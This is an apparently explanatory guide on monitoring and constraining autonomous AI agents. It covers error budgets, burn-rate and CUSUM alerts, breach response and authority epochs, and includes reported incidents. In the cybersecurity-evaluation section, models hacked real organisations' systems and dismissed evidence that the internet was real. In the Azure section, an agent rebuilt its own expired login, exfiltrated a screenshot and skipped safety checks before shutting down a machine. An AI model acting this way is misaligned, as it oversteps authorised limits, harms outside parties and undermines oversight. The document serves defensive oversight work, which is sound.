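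Li tested this on two real changes to a judge. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with a silent change of model version and in 110 of 120 runs with stricter instructions. Li also tested the common practice of comparing recent scores with the human labels at the 5% significance level every time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Checking the promotion gate every evening has the same problem.

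A new version of a judge can also be less useful without being harsher or more lenient overall. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing one version of Mistral-Small with the next changed 59% of the proposals in a judge's top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Checking only that scores kept arriving would not have revealed the problem.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a change in the cases is enough to make an unchanged judge err. An anchor set can't detect these errors on new material. If the shop starts selling furniture, its judge may misread claims about scratched tables while still scoring every old clothing case correctly, so the shop has to add newly labelled cases to the set.

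The shop can test its human auditors the same way, by occasionally slipping an old case into their queue and seeing whether they still reach the same verdict.

### Burn-rate alerts

Once the shop trusts its labels, it can set alarms on the error rate itself. An alert after a single error would go off constantly, while one that waited for the monthly total would come too late. Google therefore recommends several alerts at once, each with its own burn rate and period. Google's values translate into these numbers for the refund agent:

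| Burn rate | Long window | Share of the budget spent | Errors by the refund agent | Short window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | 5 of 17 requests | 5 minutes | Call someone at once |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | 12 of 100 | 30 minutes | Call someone at once |
| 3 | 1 day | 10% | 24 of 400 | 2 hours | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | 24 of 1,200 | 6 hours | Open a ticket |

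At a burn rate of 14.4, the agent uses 2% of its 30-day error budget each hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so a burn rate of 1 uses 1/720 of the budget each hour, and a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720. For a 98% objective, a burn rate of 14.4 means 28.8% of decisions are wrong, or about five of the 17 requests that arrive in an average hour.

The alert fires only if the burn rate is too high in both windows. The short window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does. Without it, a fault that lasted ten minutes could keep the one-hour alert active for most of the following hour. Google's short window is five minutes, but the refund agent makes only one or two decisions in that time, so it needs a longer one.

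The problem is worse for an agent that does two tasks an hour. If it has the same 98% objective, one error makes its hourly error rate 50% and its burn rate 25, which sets off the alert. Its budget is about 29 errors a month, so the alert could fire almost 29 times without the agent missing its objective.

Google suggests several remedies for services with little traffic, including longer windows, monitoring related services together and sending artificial requests. Artificial requests work well for an agent because the shop can use cases with known answers and label each result immediately. But they can also hide a fault that affects only real customers, because the successful test cases lower the overall failure rate.

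A lenient objective causes the opposite problem. With an objective of 93% or lower, even an agent that got everything wrong would have a burn rate below 14.4, so the one-hour alert could never fire.

The refund agent's one-hour alert also needs a label for every decision within the hour. Auditors examine 20 decisions a day, fewer than one an hour, so the LLM judge has to supply the labels. If the judge normally flags 4.5% of decisions, hourly checks of 17 decisions would find five or more flags by chance about once every two months, which is few enough false alarms for a person to investigate.

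The three-day alert is less useful. At its baseline error rate of 1.7%, the agent makes about 20 mistakes in three days, and by chance it will make at least 24 in about a quarter of three-day periods. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but delay detection of a modest, lasting rise in errors.

### The cumulative-sum detector

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector detects modest but lasting changes better because it adds up small pieces of evidence. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to E. S. Page's work in 1954 and the version for right-or-wrong outcomes to a 1999 paper by Reynolds and Stoumbos.

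Suppose the shop wants to know when the agent's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and updates it after every judged case:

new score = max(0, old score + step)

step after a wrong decision = ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = +0.916

step after a correct decision = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98) = −0.031

Each step updates a score based on how much better a 5% error rate explains the result than a 2% rate does. An error raises the score a lot because it is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate. A correct decision lowers the score slightly. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

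If every 50th decision is wrong, the 49 correct ones in between bring the score back to 0 before the next error. If every 20th is wrong, the 19 correct ones take away only 0.59, so the score gains about 0.33 from one error to the next and passes 4 at the eleventh error. Without the floor at 0, good performance in spring would build up a large negative score, and the agent could then do badly for weeks in summer before the alarm went off.

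At a 5% error rate, the average step is:

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163

Dividing 4 by 0.0163 gives a delay of roughly 245 judged cases. This slightly overestimates the delay because it ignores the effect of the floor, but it is close enough for planning. The time needed to judge 245 cases depends on where the labels come from.

| Source of labels | Labels per day | Time to detect the rise | Wrong decisions in that time |
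|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge of every decision | 400 | About 15 hours | 12 |
| The shop's LLM judge | 400 | About 2 days | 37 |
| Random audits | 20 | About 12 days | 245 |

The second row uses the judge from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions. When the true error rate rises from 2% to 5%, the share of decisions this judge flags rises only from about 4.5% to 6.9%. With the steps recalculated for those rates, detection takes about 750 cases.

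Audits give more trustworthy labels, but by the time they set off the alarm, the agent has made more errors than its monthly budget allows. The shop could run one detector on the judge's flags for speed and another on the audits to confirm the result.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between false alarms and delay in such monitoring. With the alarm threshold at 4, an agent that stays at exactly 2% sets off a false alarm about once every 5,700 cases. That means one about every nine months with 20 audits a day, or every two weeks if the shop has a perfect label for every decision. Raising the threshold to 5 adds about 60 cases to the delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

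The detector is much slower to catch changes smaller than the one it was built for. At a 3% error rate, the average step is slightly negative, so the score reaches 4 only when errors happen to cluster. With 20 audits a day, that takes more than six weeks on average, and the agent is missing its objective the whole time. The error budget is the better safeguard against these smaller changes because it counts every error the auditors find, and a run of correct decisions doesn't erase them.

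### Signals that need no labels

Labels take time or money, but the shop can count some things immediately for every request. The figures below are invented.

| Signal | Usual level | Worrying change | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per request | 4 | 3, because the agent may be skipping the order lookup | More simple requests |
| Requests passed to a clerk | 12 a day | 23, because unfamiliar cases may be arriving | A new rule reserves more cases for clerks |
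| Damage claims | 33 a day | 60, because fraudsters may have found a story that works | A batch of fragile goods |
| Blocked attempts | 1 a day | 10, because someone may be trying to manipulate the agent | A sale has used up the $5,000 daily limit |

*Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends comparing such measurements with an agent's normal behaviour. It lists longer outputs, more tool calls and a different mix of outputs as signs of drift that ordinary server monitoring misses.

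These signals can reveal drift much sooner than audits can. If the agent passes an average of 12 requests a day to clerks, it will pass on 23 or more by chance only about once a year, so a single such day is worth investigating. Auditors find about one mistake every three days, so they could hardly detect a change in a single day.

Blocked attempts need more careful interpretation than the other counts. Huk recommends recording the reason for each one, because a high number can mean the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or that the limit is too tight for legitimate work. A count of zero can also mislead, because the enforcement point may have stopped recording.

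#### How well they predict failures

Studies from 2026 show that such signals can reveal some failures, but most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and test runs, not deployed agents.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns normal behaviour from successful runs. At each step it checks the agent's text, uncertainty and tool use, and adds anything unusual to a cumulative sum. Across nine sets of test runs, most with planted faults, it caught 48% to 100% of the agents that got stuck in loops. It caught at most 20% of the agents that had received the wrong document, because they went on behaving normally.

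Dubey's monitor also stopped working when the model changed. Researchers often score a predictor by the probability that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the new model, the monitor scored 0.527 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After retraining on the new model's runs, it scored 0.885. A team that changes its agent's model therefore has to retrain the monitor before it can trust the alarms.

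Two simple programs did better than the monitor. One recalculated the totals an agent reported, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. At those rates, the monitor would each day raise about 67 false alarms on the refund agent's correct decisions and catch about four of its seven mistakes.

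*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests why checks like these work. In 72% of the failed runs it examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A program could act on such evidence, for example by stopping the refund agent from refusing a claim for a missing parcel when the carrier's data shows no delivery.

Some predictors of agent failure appear far more accurate than they are. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent tries two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor based only on these success rates scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but it can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

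On full benchmarks, a predictor of this kind scored up to 0.945. When the team compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors of the early steps scored about 0.50 to 0.55. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signals are therefore better at identifying difficult requests, which the shop can send to a clerk, than easy requests that are going wrong.

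An agent's stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on long research tasks. Confidence scored 0.85 once the agent had finished, but no measure of uncertainty, including confidence, scored above 0.60 halfway through. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first meant little. If the refund agent's confidence is useful, the shop should check it after the agent has decided and before the refund is paid.

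All these studies try to predict whether a single run will fail. Drift affects hundreds of decisions, but adding up a weak signal across them doesn't necessarily produce a strong one. Suppose an agent makes about 400 decisions a day, and a signal flags 30% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. If the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, the signal produces only about one more flag a day, while the daily total of around 80 normally varies by about eight. Such signals are useful for detecting an overall change in the agent's behaviour or its requests, but much less useful for detecting a rise in its error rate.

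The shop should therefore treat an unusual count as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of failure. It could raise its audits from 20 a day to 80, which would cost $560 a day instead of $140. The cumulative-sum detector would then take about three days instead of 12 to detect a rise to 5%.

People should also keep looking at what customers see. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) comes from a team that runs an agent in production and has analysed 24 of its incidents, many of them failures that no alert reported in a usable form. For two months, one person spent 30 minutes a week looking at the system from a user's point of view, and detected more than the automated monitoring did. Sixteen of the incidents, including a gateway that failed silently, left no faulty message for a person to read, so the shop still needs ordinary checks that every part of the system is running.

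## Responding to a missed objective or a breached invariant

The refund shop writes a procedure for each of four events before the agent starts paying refunds alone, so that nobody has to negotiate a response during an incident.

| Event | Who or what acts | How quickly | Authority withdrawn | Action classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast burn: errors far above the allowed rate | Monitoring software, then the manager on duty | Software at once, manager within 30 minutes | Paying without approval | Refunds up to $50 |
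| Spent budget | The autonomy schedule | The next morning, after the day's audits | Paying without approval | Refunds up to $50 |
| Blocked attempt | The enforcement point, then a clerk | Milliseconds for the refusal, the same day for the clerk | None for a single attempt | None, unless attempts accumulate |
| Breach | The ledger check, then the engineer on duty | Within 15 minutes | Making any payment, even with approval | Every class that relies on the failed check |

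### Fast burns and spent budgets

At a burn rate of 14.4, the agent makes about five wrong decisions an hour. If each costs $50, the shop loses $250 an hour, while having clerks check the 17 drafts that arrive each hour costs about $25. The software therefore restores the approval requirement as soon as the one-hour alert fires, then calls the manager. The alert will sometimes fire by chance, but an hour of unnecessary checking costs only about $25.

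If every decision suddenly went wrong, the judge would take about 20 minutes to flag five of them. Waiting another half hour for the manager would allow roughly eight more wrong decisions.

A severe fault sets off several alerts. In Google's example, an outage that uses 10% of the error budget in five minutes crosses three thresholds and triggers three notifications, unless the monitoring system suppresses the duplicates. The shop should group the notifications, or the manager may look for three separate faults.

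Some objectives are so strict that no response is fast enough to protect them. If a service with a 99.999% target fails completely, it uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a measurement. Google's remedy is to limit how much can fail at once. If a faulty change reaches only 1% of users, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

A spent error budget is less urgent than a breached invariant because the errors have accumulated over weeks. Starting the next morning, a clerk must approve each refund up to $50, as was already required for larger refunds. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lets a team release urgent fixes for the cause of the errors, even during a freeze. The shop can likewise correct the agent's instructions during a demotion, as long as the new version passes replay first.

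Under Thurgood's policy, the freeze applies whatever caused the errors, but the team may carry on with other work instead of repairs if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network fault. If the carrier's delivery data causes the refund agent's errors, the agent still loses authority, but its team need not rewrite its instructions. The policy also requires a planned repair when one kind of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget. For the refund agent, that would be more than 144 wrong decisions with the same cause.

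### When the enforcement point refuses a payment

A blocked attempt shows that the control worked. No money moved, and the shop has more evidence that the check stops real requests as well as test ones.

A blocked payment can be evidence of a wider problem with the agent. If the agent asked for $500 because it misread the refund policy, the same misreading may be producing wrong $30 refunds, which no invariant stops. Repeated blocked attempts can therefore justify a demotion even though none of them did any harm.

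When a control can miss violations, blocked attempts also suggest that others got through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent in place of a person. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At that rate, ten blocked attempts would imply about two that took effect. Checking the shop's $50 limit only requires comparing two numbers, so that check should miss none unless the program has a fault.

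When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is present, the process ends. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, so if every block ended the task, a task with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of stopping by mistake. Under Anthropic's rule, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. The system is now the standard setting on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

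The refund agent has fewer ways to retry, so a single blocked attempt sends the request to a clerk and doesn't change the agent's authority. Ten blocked attempts in a day restore the approval requirement for refunds up to $50 until a manager has read the records. Refusals caused by the $5,000 daily limit don't count toward the ten. A single attempt to contact the payment processor directly suspends the agent in every action class, because no legitimate refund requires it.

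Someone could exploit a threshold like this by sending ten manipulative complaints, which would force the clerks to check 400 drafts a day, at a cost of $600. The manager should therefore look at who sent the requests. Ten blocked attempts from one customer are a reason to restrict that customer, while ten from unrelated customers suggest a fault in the agent.

### A breach, step by step

A breach means that a control failed. The agent may have made no mistake at all, so demoting it may not help, and the shop has to stop everything that relies on the failed control. It works through seven steps:

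1. Stop new actions by opening a circuit breaker that refuses every payment. Many software circuit breakers close again by themselves once a trial request succeeds, which suits an overloaded server. After a breach, a person should close it.
2. Deal with actions in progress. Hold those that haven't left the shop, and look up the rest in the processor's ledger.
3. Reverse what can be reversed, by adding a correcting entry and not by deleting the original one.
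4. Preserve the records somewhere that neither the agent nor the enforcement point can alter them.
5. Find the cause, and look for other cases of it.
6. Repair the check, and confirm that the repaired version stops the fault that got past the old one.
7. Require fresh evidence before authority returns.

In this invented example, a customer receives the same refund twice.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
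| Tuesday 10:02 | The agent requests a $38 refund. The enforcement point permits it and the processor pays, but the processor's reply never arrives. |
| 10:03 | The enforcement point treats the missing reply as a failed payment and deletes its record. The agent asks again, and the customer receives another $38. |
| 10:15 | The ledger check, which runs every 15 minutes, finds two payments for one order. It opens the circuit breaker and calls the engineer on duty. |
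| 10:20 | The engineer holds three refunds that have permission but haven't left the shop. A fourth has gone out without a reply, so it counts as spent until the ledger shows otherwise. |
| 10:40 | The processor can't recall the second payment. The shop writes off $38 and corrects the order record and the day's total. |
| 11:00 | The engineer copies the logs, the ledger entries and the program versions to separate storage. |
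| 12:30 | The engineer finds the faulty timeout rule and searches the ledger for other double payments. There are none. |
| 15:00 | The repaired program keeps a payment on record until the ledger shows that it failed. In 100 tests with a deliberately lost reply, the old program pays twice and the new one pays once. |
| 16:15 | Payments resume. A clerk releases each one and checks the ledger afterwards. |
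| Wednesday 12:15 | The head of customer service reviews the results and lets the agent pay refunds up to $50 alone again. |

A clerk's approval would not have prevented this breach, because the fault occurred after the approval step. The circuit breaker therefore also stops refunds above $50, which clerks approve.

The engineer searches the processor's ledger because the enforcement point's own records show only one payment. The program deleted the record of the other.

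About 100 requests wait while the circuit breaker is open, and clerks then check roughly 430 decisions, at a cost of about $650. The mistake itself was only $38, but the fault also disabled the $5,000 limit, because deleting the record removed the payment from the day's total. During a long network problem, the agent could have paid the same customer repeatedly without the total rising.

The shop needs new evidence about the check. Lost replies are rare, so the engineer causes them on purpose to get it. The shop doesn't need to repeat its audits of the agent's judgement, because the agent was right that the customer deserved $38.

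### The cost of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a refund can cause the duplicate payment that the shop wants to prevent. If the agent has paid the refund but hasn't yet updated the order, the refund still looks unpaid, and a clerk who takes over may pay it again. The circuit breaker should therefore block new payments but let the system record those already made.

Interrupting a conversation also causes delay. A clerk who takes over a dispute after 15 messages has to read them all, and the customer may have to send the same photograph again. If the agent is using up its error budget too fast or has none left, it can keep talking to the customer and prepare a draft, since it has lost only the authority to pay. If the shop suspects that someone has taken control of the agent, it should stop the conversation too, because anything the agent writes could mislead the customer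 or the clerk.

### Permission that outlasts the authority behind it

A demotion changes what the agent may do next, but some actions that were already permitted may not have run yet. Suppose the enforcement point permits a $45 refund at 13:59, and at 14:00 the agent loses its authority over refunds above $20. The payment processor is slow, so the refund is still in a queue at 14:10. If the program that processes the queue checks only that the refund was once permitted, it will still pay the refund.

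Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to catch such cases. The proposal starts from the evidence behind an agent's authority, which has to be both valid and applicable:

usable evidence = evidence that is valid now and applies to current conditions

Evidence is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired. It is applicable if current conditions match those under which it was gathered. If the refund shop starts selling furniture, its audits of clothing refunds remain valid, but they don't apply to claims about scratched tables. The agent may then deserve less authority, even though neither it nor the audits have changed.

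Shajari's system recalculates the agent's authority when a relevant condition changes. It also keeps a counter, the authority epoch, and follows two rules:

- If the agent's authority has changed in any way, add 1 to the epoch. Otherwise leave it alone.
- Refuse any action whose permission carries a different epoch from the current one.

In Shajari's illustration, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system refuses it. Nobody has edited a policy, so a system that cancelled permissions only after policy changes would have placed the order. After the refusal, the agent can apply again under epoch 42.

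Shajari tested the system in one simulated trading application:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The market moved outside the conditions that the agent's evaluation covered | The largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, live trading stopped, and epoch 2 began |
| The market returned to normal | The agent's authority returned under epoch 3 |
| The same kind of market change occurred under a more risk-tolerant policy | The agent could still trade live, with orders up to $5,000 |
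| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Authority and epoch stayed the same |
| An order with permission from epoch 1 arrived during epoch 2 | The system refused it before the simulated broker received anything |

The tests show that the software follows its rules in the chosen cases. Shajari presented the outdated order directly to a checkpoint on the same computer, so the tests did not include the queue in the illustration. The system reacts only to changes that it can observe and that someone has listed as relevant. If nobody had recorded that the agent's evaluation assumed a calm market, a crash would not have changed the agent's authority.

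Even if the refund shop compares epochs just before it sends a payment, the agent could lose its authority before the processor accepts the payment. To close this gap completely, the processor would have to compare epochs itself. At 400 requests a day, a one-second gap would rarely affect a refund, so the shop can accept it, but a company that sends thousands of payments a second could not.

A single epoch also cancels more permissions than necessary. When the refund agent loses authority over refunds above $20, the permissions for waiting $10 refunds become invalid too, because they carry the old epoch. The enforcement point can approve those refunds again in milliseconds, but a person would have to renew any permission they had given. A single epoch also fails to cancel an approval that becomes outdated while the agent's authority stays the same, for example when a clerk withdraws approval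 for one $70 refund. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but hasn't built it.

### Why authority returns more slowly than it goes

Software can demote the refund agent, but only a person can promote it. This is partly because a breach at three in the morning needs a response before a manager is available. One double payment is also enough to prove that the check can fail, while correct payments can't rule out a failure, however many there are. Shajari likewise accepts that demotion may be faster than promotion, and suggests a cooling-off period so that an agent doesn't move back and forth between levels.

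An agent's authority can sometimes return automatically, as it did when Shajari's simulated market calmed down. The earlier evidence applied again, so nobody had to collect more. The refund shop could also restore its agent's authority automatically after an outage in the carrier's delivery data, because the agent hasn't changed and the data is back. It shouldn't do this after a breach or an unexplained demotion, because it can't tell whether the earlier conditions have returned.

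People who can dismiss an alarm may do so too readily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of these training environments for faults and returned each to use only after it had been fixed and recertified. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The refund shop's managers should at least have to record why they ended a demotion, so that an auditor can check the reason against the decisions that followed.

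### The 2026 test-environment incidents

The refund shop discovers its double payment within 15 minutes because a separate program checks for duplicates, whereas Anthropic took months to discover that several of its cybersecurity tests had no working boundary.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests asked the models to break into computers on a simulated network and told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models ran without the misuse filters that protect Anthropic's released products, which is normal when a test measures what a model can do.

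#### How Anthropic found the open boundary

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day when it saw signs of internet access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

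Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterward. A random 5% sample would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the six runs.

The review missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. One contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR is conducting its own investigation.

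The first search covered only the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. After a breach, an organisation cannot rely on its beliefs about where its controls were working, so it should search for the harmful effect everywhere it can.

#### What the models did at the boundary

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also said it should have been more careful about inferring what a model believed from what the model wrote.

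Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record. An organisation can't rely on a model to notice that a boundary is missing and act as if it were there.

In the fourth incident, according to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. An agent that can't complete its work needs a permitted way to give up, such as the refund agent's option to pass a request to a clerk.

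#### Repairing and testing the boundary

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, and added a classifier that watches for attempts to leave the environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The tests then resumed under new rules:

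- Testers confirm that the environment is sealed before every evaluation.
- They check that the task has a solution, because agents look further afield when it doesn't.
- The instructions state what is out of bounds as a command, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a description that may be false.
- A monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds and tells a person.

Monitors need testing too. When Anthropic ran several kinds on the records of the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A circuit breaker should therefore respond to facts that can be checked without relying on the agent's reasoning, such as an outside connection or a second entry in a ledger.

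Anthropic and Irregular thought the environment was sealed, but a single attempt to connect from inside it would have shown that it wasn't. The refund shop can run the same kind of test by trying to reach the payment processor from the agent's computer without going through the enforcement point. If the connection works, the agent shouldn't start. The shop should repeat this test after every change to the network. It should also put a double payment into a test copy of the ledger to measure how long the circuit breaker takes to open.

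One failed connection shows only that one route is closed. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to have the model look for a way out before an evaluation begins. People should watch closely, and the model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment, since a successful escape would otherwise be another breach.

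## What companies using such controls have reported

The refund shop is an invented example, but several organisations have described real agents that work under similar controls. Google and Microsoft use agents to repair faults in live computer systems, and the company Doctronic uses one to renew prescriptions in Utah. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in reporting good results.

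### Google's five levels

In May 2026, Google described the AI agents that respond to incidents in its production systems. It grades their autonomy from L0 to L4, according to which parts of the work still need a person.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Directs a series of fixes | Condition for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | None |
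| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person | Suitable tools exist and engineers use them |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person | Confidence that the agent proposes correct fixes, and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person | High precision and reliability on well-defined incidents, with strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Ability to manage a complex incident to the end, changing approach if a fix fails |

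The step from L2 to L3 matters most, because the agent then changes live systems without asking first. Google allows this step only for specific kinds of incident, after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on cases that human experts have verified. It doesn't publish the required rate, the number of cases, or who approves the step.

AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations, so an engineer must accept its proposed fix. It works at L3 for minor incidents. The refund shop makes a similar distinction, with a threshold of $50.

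### How Google tests an agent's fixes

To score an agent on a past incident, Google needs to know what the right fix was. It sorts these reference answers into three grades:

| Grade | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Bronze | Software labels the incident using rules of thumb |
| Silver | Software labels the incident, and Google calibrates its confidence against gold answers |
| Gold | A human expert verifies the answer |

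Errors in the bronze answers can make an agent look better or worse than it is. If one in ten bronze answers had the wrong fix, an agent that was always right would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents, then uses their gold answers to calibrate the silver ones. The refund shop uses human labels in the same way to correct its LLM judge's count.

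Writing gold answers is tedious, so Google collects them during ordinary work. When an engineer declares that an incident is under control, software suggests which fix worked, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This produces a steady supply of labels, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion. The shop avoids this problem by having its auditors record their own verdict before they see any other.

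Every night, Google tests its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents. An LLM judge grades how the agent investigated, including its reasoning and use of tools. An ordinary program scores the final fix, which must match the gold answer exactly. If a faulty release caused the incident, the agent must name the right program and version, not just propose a "rollback". In a test like this, the refund agent would fail if it answered "pay part of the refund" but could pass with "pay $38 on this order".

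With exact matching, the most important verdict doesn't depend on an LLM judge. But it can be too strict, because an incident may have several good fixes. An agent that moved traffic to other servers would be marked wrong if the engineer had solved the same problem with a rollback.

### One fix, from proposal to verification

AI Operator can't run commands on live systems directly. It sends each proposed fix to Actus, a separate service that does the job of the shop's enforcement point. Suppose AI Operator wants to drain a cell, which means directing traffic away from one group of servers. The request goes through six steps:

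1. AI Operator chooses the drain from the list of tools that Actus offers, and Actus turns the request into a concrete plan.
2. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the result and how much of the system it would affect, without changing anything.
3. Actus checks that the drain relates to an open incident, that no other action conflicts with it and that the remaining servers have enough capacity.
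4. A risk check considers current conditions, such as other deployments, active incidents, the time of day and the state of the error budget.
5. If the risk is too high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
6. After the drain, Actus checks whether it took effect. AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.

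Engineers can also press a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere.

The risk check is necessary because a drain that is harmless at a quiet time can be dangerous when traffic peaks. Actus responds to current conditions, so it lowers the autonomy level of only one request, and AI Operator can still handle the next minor incident alone. The refund shop's demotions last longer because they respond to evidence about the agent.

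The error budget in the risk check belongs to the service, not to AI Operator. If the service has had many failures, a fix could be too risky for L3 even if the agent caused none of them. Google doesn't describe a separate budget for the agent's own wrong decisions.

The automatic downgrade also depends on engineers being able to judge the requests they receive. Google considers it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially and wants its engineers to design safety limits instead. But the downgrade sends them the riskiest requests, often during an unusual incident, and engineers who rarely repair systems by hand may struggle to judge those requests.

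### What Google has measured

Google's two main results concern tools that help people. The first suggests a likely cause to the engineer handling an incident. In a controlled comparison, it cut the mean time to mitigate (the average time to stop an incident's harmful effects) by 10%. The second builds a dashboard of relevant evidence for each incident, and it cut the mean time to mitigate by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports.

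If incidents previously took an hour on average, these reductions would cut that to 54 and about 34 minutes. The figures don't show that the dashboard is the better tool, because it supports only some incidents and Google mentions a controlled comparison only for the suggested causes. They also don't show how well an agent performs alone, because an engineer still decides what to do in both cases.

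Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and describes one that the agent resolved and one that it misdiagnosed. After the misdiagnosis, an LLM judge criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. Google's white paper gives no error rate for autonomous fixes, no numerical threshold for promotion and no count of breaches. It explains the design of the controls in detail, but an outsider can't use it to judge how often they fail.

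### How Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. After running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft concluded that it could not rely on controls within the agent's reach. Microsoft describes four mistakes that led to this conclusion, none of which involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | What made it possible | Microsoft's current control |
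|---|---|---|
| When its access to the code-hosting site GitHub expired, it rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials | It could read the source code of its own control software | The control software and the real credentials stay outside the agent's environment |
| It uploaded a test screenshot to a public website to extract the text | It could connect to any website | The network blocks outgoing connections by default |
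| It came across a customer's credential, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it | Tool output went straight to the model | Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets first |
| It shut down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed and a past case looked similar | The approval policy didn't cover the route it used | Every change needs a person's approval |

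Microsoft originally kept the agent's code, credentials and control software on one machine, so the agent could inspect or alter the checks on its own commands. Microsoft now runs the code the agent writes in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can install programs and edit files freely inside the microVM, but the software that enforces its limits runs elsewhere.

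The agent's tools still have to log in to other systems, but they receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the microVM swaps in the real one as the request leaves. Each placeholder is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. If the agent leaks a placeholder, whoever finds it can't use it to log in.

Microsoft also limits the agent to the authority of the person using it. Several people share each agent, so someone with read-only access could otherwise ask it to make a change that requires administrator permissions. That person could also put a harmful instruction into the agent's shared memory, where it might influence an administrator's later session. Before the agent starts work, the user's role now determines which tools, memory and credentials it gets.

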